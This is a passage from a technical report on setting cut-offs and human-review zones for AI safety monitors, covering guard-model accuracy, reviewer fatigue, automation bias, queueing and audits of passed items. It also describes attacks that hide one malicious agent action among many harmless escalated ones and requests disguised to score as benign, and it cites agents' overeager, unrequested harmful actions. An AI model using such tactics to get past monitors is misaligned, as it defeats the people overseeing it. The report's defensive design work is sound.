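| What the model read | Dangerous tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Giving the model more text made it more likely to judge a task dangerous, but no better at recognising the safe twins. Asking it to predict a command's effects reduced harm further but did not reduce false blocks. The model could tell most of the dangerous tasks from their safe twins only when it observed the effects.

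The condition for having an indeterminate zone determines how much such a review is worth. One guard model in the study, TS-Guard, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of dangerous tasks and also blocked 8.8% of safe twins. Its Youden's index on these tasks is therefore zero, so escalating to it would have no value. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of safe twins, which gives an index of 0.83. At the costs in the running example, a review by Caper would be worth up to 8.2 units.

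Caper cost 1.9 cents per task, compared with 1.7 cents for the same approving model without the report, and its median decision took about three seconds. But it can undo only what happens inside the isolated copy, so Wu and colleagues had to disable network access. It also observes only one run, so a tool that does its damage later would look harmless. A second stage that uses different evidence still has blind spots, but they overlap less with the first stage's.

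## Escalating to people: accuracy, fatigue and capacity

The reviewer in the running example catches 80% of the harmful items it sees, however many arrive. People may catch far fewer, and a team can read only so many items a day. Both limits change where the two cut-offs should go.

### Anthropic's test of people against its classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic compared auto mode with the people who would otherwise approve an agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

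The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. If the testers had checked the 116 commands that auto mode passed, the combined system would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%. If they had instead reviewed the commands that auto mode blocked, and could overrule it, the system would have stopped only 13%. That 13% is probably too low, because people are likely to look more carefully at a command when they know a classifier has flagged it.

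Anthropic makes auto mode and used the study to justify turning it on by default. The testers had little to lose from a bad command because the code wasn't theirs, and they were also trying to get a coding task done. Dedicated reviewers might do much better. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and people may be more careful than usual when being evaluated. The fall during a session is hard to interpret, since testers who click through quickly see more prompts. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the study measures their sensitivity but not their specificity.

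In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate is weak evidence by itself, because most prompts are for harmless actions. In the running example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.3% of escalated items. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, though they can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

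Anthropic found that 62% of users had avoided prompts by either turning off permission checks or choosing "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

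Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

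### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss something they seldom see, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

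The effect also occurs in trained professionals. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners.

Harmful items are just as rare in a monitor's review queue. In the running example, 30 of the 4,093 escalated items are harmful, or about one in 135. The upper cut-off makes this worse, because the monitor blocks the most obvious attacks before a reviewer sees them. An operator who tests reviewers on a set that is half harmful will therefore overestimate how many attacks the reviewers catch. If rarity raised the reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 30%, the upper threshold would fall from 4.1% to 2.7%.

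Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched for a letter among similar shapes. Without any help, the students missed 32% of the targets, and they never looked at the target in more than half of those cases. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most such misses to lapses of attention. Reading a long transcript is a different task, but a reviewer can also skip the important line.

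### What clinical alerts show about fatigue

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that hospital software gives them about drug interactions, allergies and doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Experts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are careless or that the alerts are bad.

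Researchers also disagree about what makes people stop responding. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million reminders sent to 112 clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw did not affect acceptance, and responses to six new reminders did not decline over time.

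These are associations between clinicians, so they don't prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. But they suggest that an operator should worry more about interruptions within one task and repeated alerts about the same thing than about the total number of items a reviewer sees. An agent that asks for permission 50 times in a session produces both. If a reviewer has already judged an action and nothing relevant has changed, the system should reuse that decision.

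### How a machine's verdict influences reviewers

People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

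Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who could consult sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors in half of the cases.

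Doctors who check AI drafts miss many errors too. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to a summary by the medical information service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors did not deal with the errors adequately.

The same thing can happen when an AI flags a problem. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-made video advertisements with the help of an AI judge. They accepted 75% of its findings about wrongly depicted products, although only 46% of its findings matched labels made without seeing the judge's findings.

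*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) is one of two studies that looked at cases where a model was unsure, which are the ones a monitor would escalate. People checked whether sentences were factually correct. When the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people working alone were right 69% of the time, compared with 60% for the model. This is good evidence for escalating uncertain items to people. But people relied too heavily on the model when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or confidence. Showing them two opposing verdicts seemed to reduce the problem.

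*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 122 low-confidence items. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the model was right, but did not clearly improve it when the model was wrong. An operator should therefore let reviewers reach a verdict before showing them the monitor's score.

People do catch errors in some settings. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition software in medicine, reports that human editing reduced the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Editors who find mistakes in most notes have more reason to keep looking than reviewers who find one harmful item in 135.

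### The zone with a weak reviewer

To see what Anthropic's result would mean for the running example, suppose that the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful items. Assume also that they clear 97% of benign ones, in line with the approval rate in ordinary use. The cost formulas then give

lower threshold = 1.3 / 136.3 = 0.95%

upper threshold = 8.7 / 873.7 = 1.0%

The next table compares this reviewer with others, all at a cost of 1 per review. Its last three rows use the testers' results with the same 97% assumption.

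| Reviewer | Harmful caught | Benign cleared | Zone | Reviews a day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 80% | 95% | 0.19% to 4.1% | 4,093 | 25,000 |
| Weaker reviewer | 50% | 95% | 0.30% to 1.7% | 2,380 | 31,700 |
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 97% | 0.76% to 1.04% | 340 | 34,800 |
| Testers, overall | 13.6% | 97% | 0.95% to 1.0% | 45 | 34,900 |
| Testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 97% | None | 0 | 34,900 |

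With the testers' overall rate, the best rule escalates about 45 items a day and saves roughly 1 unit compared with having no reviewer. Even this zone would disappear if the testers cleared 96% of benign items instead of the assumed 97%.

Setting the cut-offs for a good reviewer and then employing a weak one is much worse. If the operator kept the cut-offs at 1.71 and 2.75 but the reviewer performed like the testers, the system would let through 36 harmful items a day instead of 16. The daily cost would be about 44,200, 27% higher than with no reviewer.

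A weak reviewer is more useful when false blocks carry a larger loss. If the loss from blocking a benign item were 100 instead of 10, the escalation zone for the same reviewer would run from 2.9% to 10%. The reviewer would still release most of the harmful items they saw, but they would also release 97% of the benign ones, and each benign release would avoid ten times as much loss.

### Fitting the zone to the team's capacity

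Suppose the team can do only 1,000 of the 4,093 daily reviews in the running example. The operator can find the best cut-offs for this limit by raising r, the cost of a review in the formulas, above its true value until the expected number of escalated items falls to 1,000. The monitor escalates about 1,940 items a day when r is 3, 1,040 when r is 5, and 1,000 when r is 5.1.

At that price, the thresholds are 0.70% and 2.1%, or scores of 2.15 and 2.52. Both cut-offs move towards 2.27, which is the best single cut-off and the score at which a second opinion is most useful.

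The next table compares this approach with keeping the original zone and reviewing a random 1,000 of the escalated items. Each review counts as its actual loss of 1.

| Rule | Daily cost |
|---|---|
| No reviewer, single cut-off at 2.27 | 34,900 |
| Zone from 1.71 to 2.75, unreviewed items pass | 38,600 |
| Zone from 1.71 to 2.75, unreviewed items blocked | 46,500 |
| Zone from 1.71 to 2.75, unreviewed items decided by the cut-off at 2.27 | 32,500 |
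| Zone from 2.15 to 2.52, all escalated items reviewed | 29,500 |
| Zone from 1.71 to 2.75, all escalated items reviewed | 25,000 |

An operator who escalates more cases than the team can read, then either passes or blocks all the unread ones, does worse than an operator with no reviewers. The narrower escalation zone achieves slightly more than half of the possible saving with a quarter of the reviews.

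The operator can also use the price of 5.1 to decide when to hire. It is the value of the last review the team can fit in, so one more review a day would save about 4 units after subtracting the review's own cost. If the same team serves several monitors, the operator should use one price for all of them. Otherwise, staff will spend time on one queue when they could prevent more harm by working on another.

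This calculation treats the reviewer's accuracy as constant up to the limit. Turan instead simulated a reviewer who tires. This reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each one after that, down to a minimum of 20%. Escalating everything let through 57% of the dangerous actions, while escalating 64% of actions let through 42%. The shape of the decline is an assumption, so the simulation shows only that more review can make a system less safe if people tire in this way.

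Attackers could exploit such fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones that the monitor is likely to escalate. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless filler actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success against a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions. Against a guard that escalated 26% of them, the attacker needed more than 100 filler actions to have any chance. An operator can make this attack harder by limiting how many items one account can add to the review queue.

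### Why items wait even when the team can keep up

A team that can do 1,000 reviews a day will have a queue even if only 900 items arrive, because items don't arrive at even intervals. Some have to wait when several arrive at once, and reviewers can't use quiet periods to work ahead.

In the simplest model from queueing theory, items arrive at random, the lengths of reviews vary widely, and one reviewer works at a time. The average wait before a review starts is

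average review time × load / (1 − load)

where load is the number of arrivals divided by capacity. A service that does 1,000 reviews around the clock spends 86 seconds on each. The average wait is about 6 minutes with 800 items a day, 13 minutes with 900, 27 minutes with 950 and 2.4 hours with 990. At 1,000 the queue keeps growing. If every review took exactly the same time, the waits would be half as long, but they would rise in the same way.

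The operator should therefore leave some capacity unused. Narrowing the zone further, so that the monitor escalates 800 items a day instead of 1,000, would raise the daily cost from 29,500 to about 30,400. This 3% increase is worth accepting because the wait would be 6 minutes, whereas at 1,000 items a day the queue would keep growing.

If the team works eight hours a day and traffic is steady, two-thirds of the items arrive when nobody is there to review them. If an attack raised the number of harmful items tenfold and the cut-offs stayed at 2.15 and 2.52, about 1,100 items a day would arrive and the backlog would grow by 100 a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload and tracking the age of the queue. When reviewers fall behind, the operator can pause low-priority agents or add staff.

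### What should happen to an item while it waits

While an item waits for review, the system can hold it or, if the action is easy to reverse, let it through and undo it later if the reviewer objects. For example, it can let through an edit to a file that has a saved earlier version. It has to hold a doubtful answer to a user's question, because the answer can't be taken back once the user has read it.

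Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an effective gate, where a rejection stops the action, from an advisory review, where staff can record a rejection but the action can still go ahead. If an operator lets items run while they wait for review, the review is advisory unless the system can reverse them.

Approval should apply only to the exact action the reviewer saw. If a file or recipient changes during a long wait, the item needs another review.

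Once an item has waited past a set time limit, the system should decide using the threshold that applies without a reviewer. In the running example, it should pass the item if the probability of harm is below 1% and block it otherwise. Anthropic uses a stricter default when Claude Code runs without a user present. The program stops after too many blocked actions because there is nobody to ask.

Because r includes the user's wait, a long queue raises r. A higher r narrows the zone, which shortens the queue. The operator may therefore need to repeat the calculation a few times until the assumed and actual waits agree.

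### Fewer and richer cases

Hospitals have reduced alert fatigue by sending fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an American centre whose system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted more of those that remained. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested software that flagged only 2.3% of prescriptions and suggested what might be missing or wrong. Doctors accepted 57% of its alerts.

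Neither result comes from a randomised comparison, and a higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that patients are safer. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that researchers have tried the main remedies, such as ranking alerts by severity, only at single sites.

There is better evidence that reviewers of AI agents need more information about each case. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent proposed sending the auditor a file that looked harmless but was built from the raw invoices.

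Each volunteer used one of four displays and judged six harmful and six benign actions.

| Display | Harmful actions approved | Benign actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

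Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The volunteers also knew they were judging actions, and half of the actions were harmful, so they would probably miss more harmful actions in a real queue.

The fuller display takes twice as long to review, so it is most useful when the team has enough time to read it. Suppose that reviewers in the running example perform like these volunteers and have time for 1,000 short reviews or about 490 full ones. The daily cost is then nearly the same, at about 33,300 with short reviews and 33,000 with full ones. If the operator can hire as many reviewers as it wants and a full review costs 2 units, the daily cost is 33,100 with short reviews and 31,200 with full ones.

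### Planted test items

Airports in many countries add fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn at once whether they spotted one, and those who do badly over a month have to retrain. An operator could similarly add known attacks to the review queue, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends.

Planted items can also make people better at finding real ones. In the eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, students found 76% of real targets with planted items and 68% without them, with no significant change in false alarms. A further experiment suggested that planted items helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

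The planted items have to resemble the real ones. When students searched for two letters but the planted trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Planting last year's attacks may therefore not improve detection of new ones.

Planted items also use up reviews. In the eye-tracking experiment, they made up a quarter of the trials in the block that included them. If the team in the running example devoted 250 of its 1,000 reviews to planted items, losing those real reviews would add about 1,400 units a day to the total loss. An 8-point rise in detection would remove only about 700, because few harmful items reach the queue. A smaller number of planted items is still useful for measuring detection. With 20 a day, the operator could estimate after five days what share of them reviewers catch, to within about 8 points if the share is near 80%.

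According to Becker and colleagues, people doing visual searches still missed rare targets when researchers made them wait before answering or showed them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. A compulsory delay on an approval button may therefore annoy users without making them more careful.

### A second reviewer

Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people look for rare targets reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

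Adding a second reviewer also lowers the daily cost only slightly. Suppose two reviewers judge every escalated item in the running example and the system blocks it if either objects. If their errors are independent, they catch 96% of harmful items and clear 90% of benign ones. The best escalation zone then runs from 0.31% to 14%, and the daily cost is about 24,400, which is 2% lower than with one reviewer. The reduction would be smaller if both reviewers tended to miss the same harmful items.

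Two reviewers as weak as Anthropic's testers would together catch at most about 25% of harmful items if their errors were independent. Their joint verdict would be worth up to 1.9 units but cost 2. A second reviewer makes more sense for the few items where a miss would be very harmful.

### Which items to review first

The best review order depends on what happens to items that nobody reviews in time. If those items pass, staff should start with the greatest expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its cost. For example, reviewing an item with a 2.1% chance of being harmful might save about 16 units, before counting the cost of the review, while reviewing one with a 0.7% chance saves 5. However, a 0.7% chance of losing 10,000 units comes before a 2.1% chance of losing 1,000.

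If unreviewed items stay blocked, the best review order reverses for items with the same costs. Reviewing the riskier item then saves about 5 units, while reviewing the safer one saves 8, because the main benefit of review is releasing legitimate work. An operator who holds every escalated item and reviews the most suspicious first makes the users most likely to be innocent wait longest.

Any fixed order can leave some items at the back of the queue indefinitely, so the time limit should apply to every item. The operator should also pick a few items at random for early review. Otherwise, reviewers will rarely see the items the monitor ranks lowest, and nobody will notice if a new kind of attack is among them.

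## Checking the cut-offs when harmful cases are few

In the running example, the score curves, the prevalence and the reviewer's accuracy are known. A real operator has to estimate them from labelled items, and harmful items are scarce.

Before launch, the operator can do part of the check without labels by running the rule silently on live traffic for a week or two and counting how many items it would have blocked, escalated and passed. In the running example, this would show that reviewers should expect about 4,090 items a day. It is much harder to find out how much harm the rule lets through.

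### What 52 cases can show

In Anthropic's test, auto mode missed nine of 52 real overeager actions, a miss rate of 17%. The usual 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 7% to 28%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed by simulation that such intervals are too narrow for small test sets. With 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a test finds no errors, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero.

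Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson for yes-or-no results. With an observed rate p, n cases and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For nine misses in 52 cases, this gives an interval of 9% to 30% for the miss rate. At the same miss rate, the interval would be 12% to 23% with 200 cases and 15% to 19% with 1,000 cases.

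Even the Wilson interval assumes the cases are independent. If the 52 actions had come in groups of four from the same sessions, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would contain about as much information as 21 independent cases. The interval would then be roughly 7% to 38%. An operator should count sessions or attackers as well as items.

A monitor that misses no harmful cases in a test may still have a true miss rate above zero. If that rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact numbers of trials for the same confidence level. With no failures, 29 trials show that a failure rate is below 10%, 299 that it is below 1%, and 2,995 that it is below 0.1%. If auto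 mode had caught all 52 actions, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 5.6%, at the same confidence level.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed testing budget, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety. Counting borderline cases as harm raises the harm rate and can make a test informative again, but the test then measures a milder kind of harm.

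### How far the cut-offs themselves could move

An operator can use the *bootstrap* to see how much a cut-off depends on the particular cases in a sample. They draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled items, allowing repeats, and recalculate the cut-off. They do this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the resulting cut-offs as an interval.

Suppose the operator of the running example has 52 harmful items and sets the lower cut-off so that 10% of them score below it. The bootstrap interval would typically run from about 1.4 to 2.2.

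| Lower cut-off, with the upper one at 2.75 | Harmful items passed without review | Reviews a day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 5 | 7,800 | 27,100 |
| 1.71 | 10 | 4,090 | 25,000 |
| 2.2 | 21 | 1,110 | 29,600 |

The cost varies much less than the workload, and every row has a lower cost than the best single cut-off's 34,900. So 52 cases are enough to justify a zone but too few to decide how many reviewers to hire.

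The operator can narrow the interval by assuming a shape for the curves. If they fit a normal curve to the 52 harmful scores and know the benign curve and the prevalence, the uncertainty is only about 0.12 for the lower cost-based cut-off and 0.06 for the upper one. Most of that precision comes from the assumption. If the prevalence were wrong by a factor of two, both cut-offs would move by 0.23, which is more than the sampling error.

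Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow in small samples. The bootstrap also cannot account for types of attack missing from the sample.

### Why synthetic cases do not settle it

Developers can generate as many attacks as they like. Anthropic's second test used 1,000 synthetic data leaks, of which auto mode missed 5.7%. The interval, 4.4% to 7.3%, is much narrower than the one for the real actions and does not overlap it. Testing a million synthetic leaks would measure the synthetic miss rate almost exactly but reveal nothing more about the 17% miss rate on real actions. The two tests cover different behaviour, which may explain part of the gap, but an operator who had only the synthetic figure would have expected a third as many misses as the test on real actions found.

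Synthetic cases are still useful for checking that an update has not stopped the monitor from detecting a known attack. They can also show that a rule is bad, since a monitor that misses obvious synthetic attacks will probably miss real ones.

Test results are also less reliable if developers have already used the test cases to adjust the system. Anthropic tuned auto mode's first stage on the same real actions it used for the test, so that stage's miss rate of 6.6% is probably too low. An operator with so few real cases could derive the cut-offs from costs and a calibration curve fitted to other data, and save all the real cases for the test.

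### Misses that nobody looks for

Staff examine escalated items and users complain about blocked ones, but normally nobody examines the items that pass. Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented cancer screening programme for 500 people, in which most people with an abnormal scan have a biopsy but few of the others do.

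| Scan | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The *Begg–Greenes correction* takes the cancer rate among biopsied people with each scan result and applies it to everyone with that result, as in the last column. This lowers the sensitivity to 57% (67 of 117) and raises the specificity from 58% to 91%.

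The correction depends heavily on how many misses happen to be found. If the 40 biopsies of people with normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers simulated a programme with 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the definitive test. The 95% intervals for the corrected area under the ROC curve contained the true value only 77% of the time.

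The problem is worse in the running example, where about one passed item in 10,000 is harmful. If staff label a random 3,000 of the day's passed items, they will find 0.3 harmful ones on average. On almost three days in four they would find none, and the corrected sensitivity (counting escalated items as caught) would be 100%. On most other days they would find one, which would count as 32 misses when scaled up to all the day's passed items and give a sensitivity of 74%. The true sensitivity is 90%, and no single day's audit can give an estimate close to that.

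The correction also assumes that only the test result determined who was verified. El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, applied it to a needle test for breast cancer. Of 771 tumours with a negative result, doctors examined tissue from 139 and found 24 cancers. The correction therefore added an estimated 109 cancers among the remaining 632. But doctors had followed up 472 of those 632 with later scans, and only one was malignant. They had evidently taken tissue from the lumps that looked worrying for other reasons. The corrected sensitivity of 86% is probably much too low, and the uncorrected 97% closer to the truth. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, offer newer corrections, but these make the same kind of assumption.

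For a monitor, the bias could go either way. If staff check only the passed items that someone has reported, the correction will overestimate the miss rate. Anthropic's 52 actions probably have the opposite bias, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test excludes actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier also tends to miss the actions that people miss, the true miss rate is above 17%.

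### Designing an audit of passed items

The remedy is to choose the items to audit at random, with known probabilities that need not be equal. In the running example, most of the harmful items that pass have scores just below the lower cut-off, so staff should label more items there. Here is one way to divide 3,000 labels a day.

| Score of passed item | Items a day | Harmful among them | Labelled | Items each label stands for |
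|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.71 | 11,500 | 7.6 | 1,400 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 34,100 | 2.1 | 1,200 | 28 |
| Below 0 | 49,950 | 0.1 | 400 | 125 |

Staff would find about one harmful item a day instead of 0.3. To estimate the total number of misses, the operator multiplies each find by the number in the last column. Without this step, the estimate would be far too high, because the audit looks where harm is more common. After 30 days and 90,000 labels, the operator could estimate the average number of misses a day to within about 4 either way, compared with 6 for a purely random sample. That is still a rough estimate, because the true number is 10.

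Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a related design. They divided the items into groups by a simple feature, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and within each group favoured items whose model score suggested an error. On a handwritten-digit dataset where the model was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 chosen at random, though the gain was usually smaller. On a breast cancer dataset, favouring suspected errors without grouping the items first did slightly worse than random sampling, because the score was a poor guide to the errors.

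That weakness is serious when attackers disguise their requests. The disguised attacks described earlier score like benign items, so about half of them fall below zero, where the audit in the table labels only one item in 125. The audit's estimate for these attacks has more than twice the variance of one from a random sample. An operator who worries mainly about disguised attacks should spread the labels more evenly across the scores. Searching the history of accounts already caught attacking also helps, but the estimate must exclude attacks found this way because their chances of being selected are unknown.

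The auditors have to be more accurate than ordinary reviewers. Someone who correctly clears 95% of benign items would still wrongly flag about 150 of the 3,000, making the one real miss hard to pick out. At least one other person should therefore confirm every apparent miss, without seeing the monitor's score. At the running example's price for a review, the audit costs 3,000 units a day, or 12% of the system's daily cost. A cheaper design uses a strong model to screen many more passed items and has people check what it flags. This will find more misses, but it won't measure those the model also fails to flag, so people still need to label some of the items it clears.

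### Reporting the undecided items

A report on a three-way rule needs a table with three rows and two columns. This table is for the cut-offs of 1.71 and 2.75.

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 60 | 300 |
| Escalated | 30 | 4,063 |
| Passed | 10 | 95,537 |

A single pair of accuracy figures hides a choice about the middle row.

| Treatment of escalated items | Sensitivity | Specificity |
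|---|---|---|
| Left out | 86% | 99.7% |
| Counted as flagged | 90% | 95.6% |
| Counted as errors | 60% | 95.6% |
| Counted as the reviewer decided | 84% | 99.5% |

Leaving escalated items out of the sensitivity calculation means a monitor can score higher just by escalating more. If the operator lowered the lower cut-off to 1, the monitor would block the same items and escalate about 15,600, but its sensitivity "on the cases it decided" would rise from 86% to 96%.

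The third row follows the *intention-to-diagnose* rule, which counts an undecided result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. Some descriptions, including Landsheer's, swap the two labels. Schütz's German doctoral thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013), applied the rule to scans of the heart's arteries. Of 120 studies, only 26 gave enough information to fill in a table with three rows. In those 26, the pooled sensitivity was 98.2% without the unreadable scans and 92.7% with them counted as errors. The positive likelihood ratio fell from 9.1 to 4.4.

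Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, argue that the intention-to-diagnose rule is too harsh. If a result is missing for reasons unrelated to what the test would have shown, leaving it out does not bias sensitivity or specificity. In their simulations, the rule understated both by about 12% when 10% of results were missing in this way.

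Their argument is sound for technical failures, such as a monitor that times out at random. It does not apply to escalated items, because the monitor escalates them based on their scores. For those items, the last row of the table is the best summary of the whole system if someone has measured how accurately the reviewer judges them. Otherwise, an intention-to-diagnose analysis gives a lower limit. A careful report would give both and count technical failures separately.

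Few medical studies do this well. Across 22 reviews, an average of 35% of studies properly reported unclear results, but Shinkins and colleagues note that the share in individual reviews ranged from 0% to 66%. In *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022) checked 114 studies in the journal *European Radiology* against STARD, the standard checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Only 11 explained how they had handled indeterminate results. The number fell from 7 of 42 studies in 2015 to 4 of 72 in 2019, even though the journal began encouraging authors to use the checklist in 2017. Of the 114 studies, 18 gave a full table of test results against true conditions, and 6 justified their sample size.

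The checklist would suit monitors too. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, a guide to one of its items, asks authors to report how often results were indeterminate and why. Under another item, researchers should report how they chose their cut-offs and whether they did so before seeing the results. Fewer than half of the radiology studies satisfied that item. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) presents a version of the checklist for AI-based medical tests.

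### What to track after launch

The number of items in each zone is the easiest figure to track. The operator should also track the share of escalated items that prove harmful (the reviewers' yield) and the same share for blocked items. The next table shows how three changes in the running example would affect these figures if the cut-offs stayed the same.

| Change | Blocked by the monitor | Escalated | Harmful share of escalated | Harmful share of blocked | Harmful items let through |
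|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 4,090 | 0.7% | 17% | 16 |
| Harm becomes twice as common | 420 | 4,120 | 1.5% | 29% | 32 |
| All scores rise by 0.2 | 610 | 6,040 | 0.4% | 11% | 12 |
| Harmful scores fall by 1 | 320 | 4,100 | 0.9% | 7% | 46 |

The number of escalated items hardly changes when harm becomes more common or harder to detect, because nearly all of these items are benign. A jump in that number therefore probably means that benign scores have changed. When harm becomes more common, the harmful share rises among both blocked and escalated items. When attackers learn to score lower, reviewers find slightly more harm, but the harmful share of blocked items falls sharply. This last change is the most dangerous of the three, and an operator who watched only the number of escalated items would miss it. Labelling all 360 blocked items takes little work and would reveal it within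 a day or two.

If benign scores have moved, the operator needs to know whether the cause is the monitor, the monitored model or the users. Running the monitor every day on a fixed set of stored items helps to separate these causes. If the scores on this set change, the monitor has changed. If they stay the same while scores on live traffic move, the traffic has changed. The operator can then send stored prompts to the monitored model again. If its new replies score differently from the old ones, an update to that model is the likely cause.

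Probes are an exception because they read the monitored model's activations. An update to that model can change a probe's scores on identical text even if the probe itself hasn't changed. The operator should recalibrate the probe after every update, before the new model takes live traffic.

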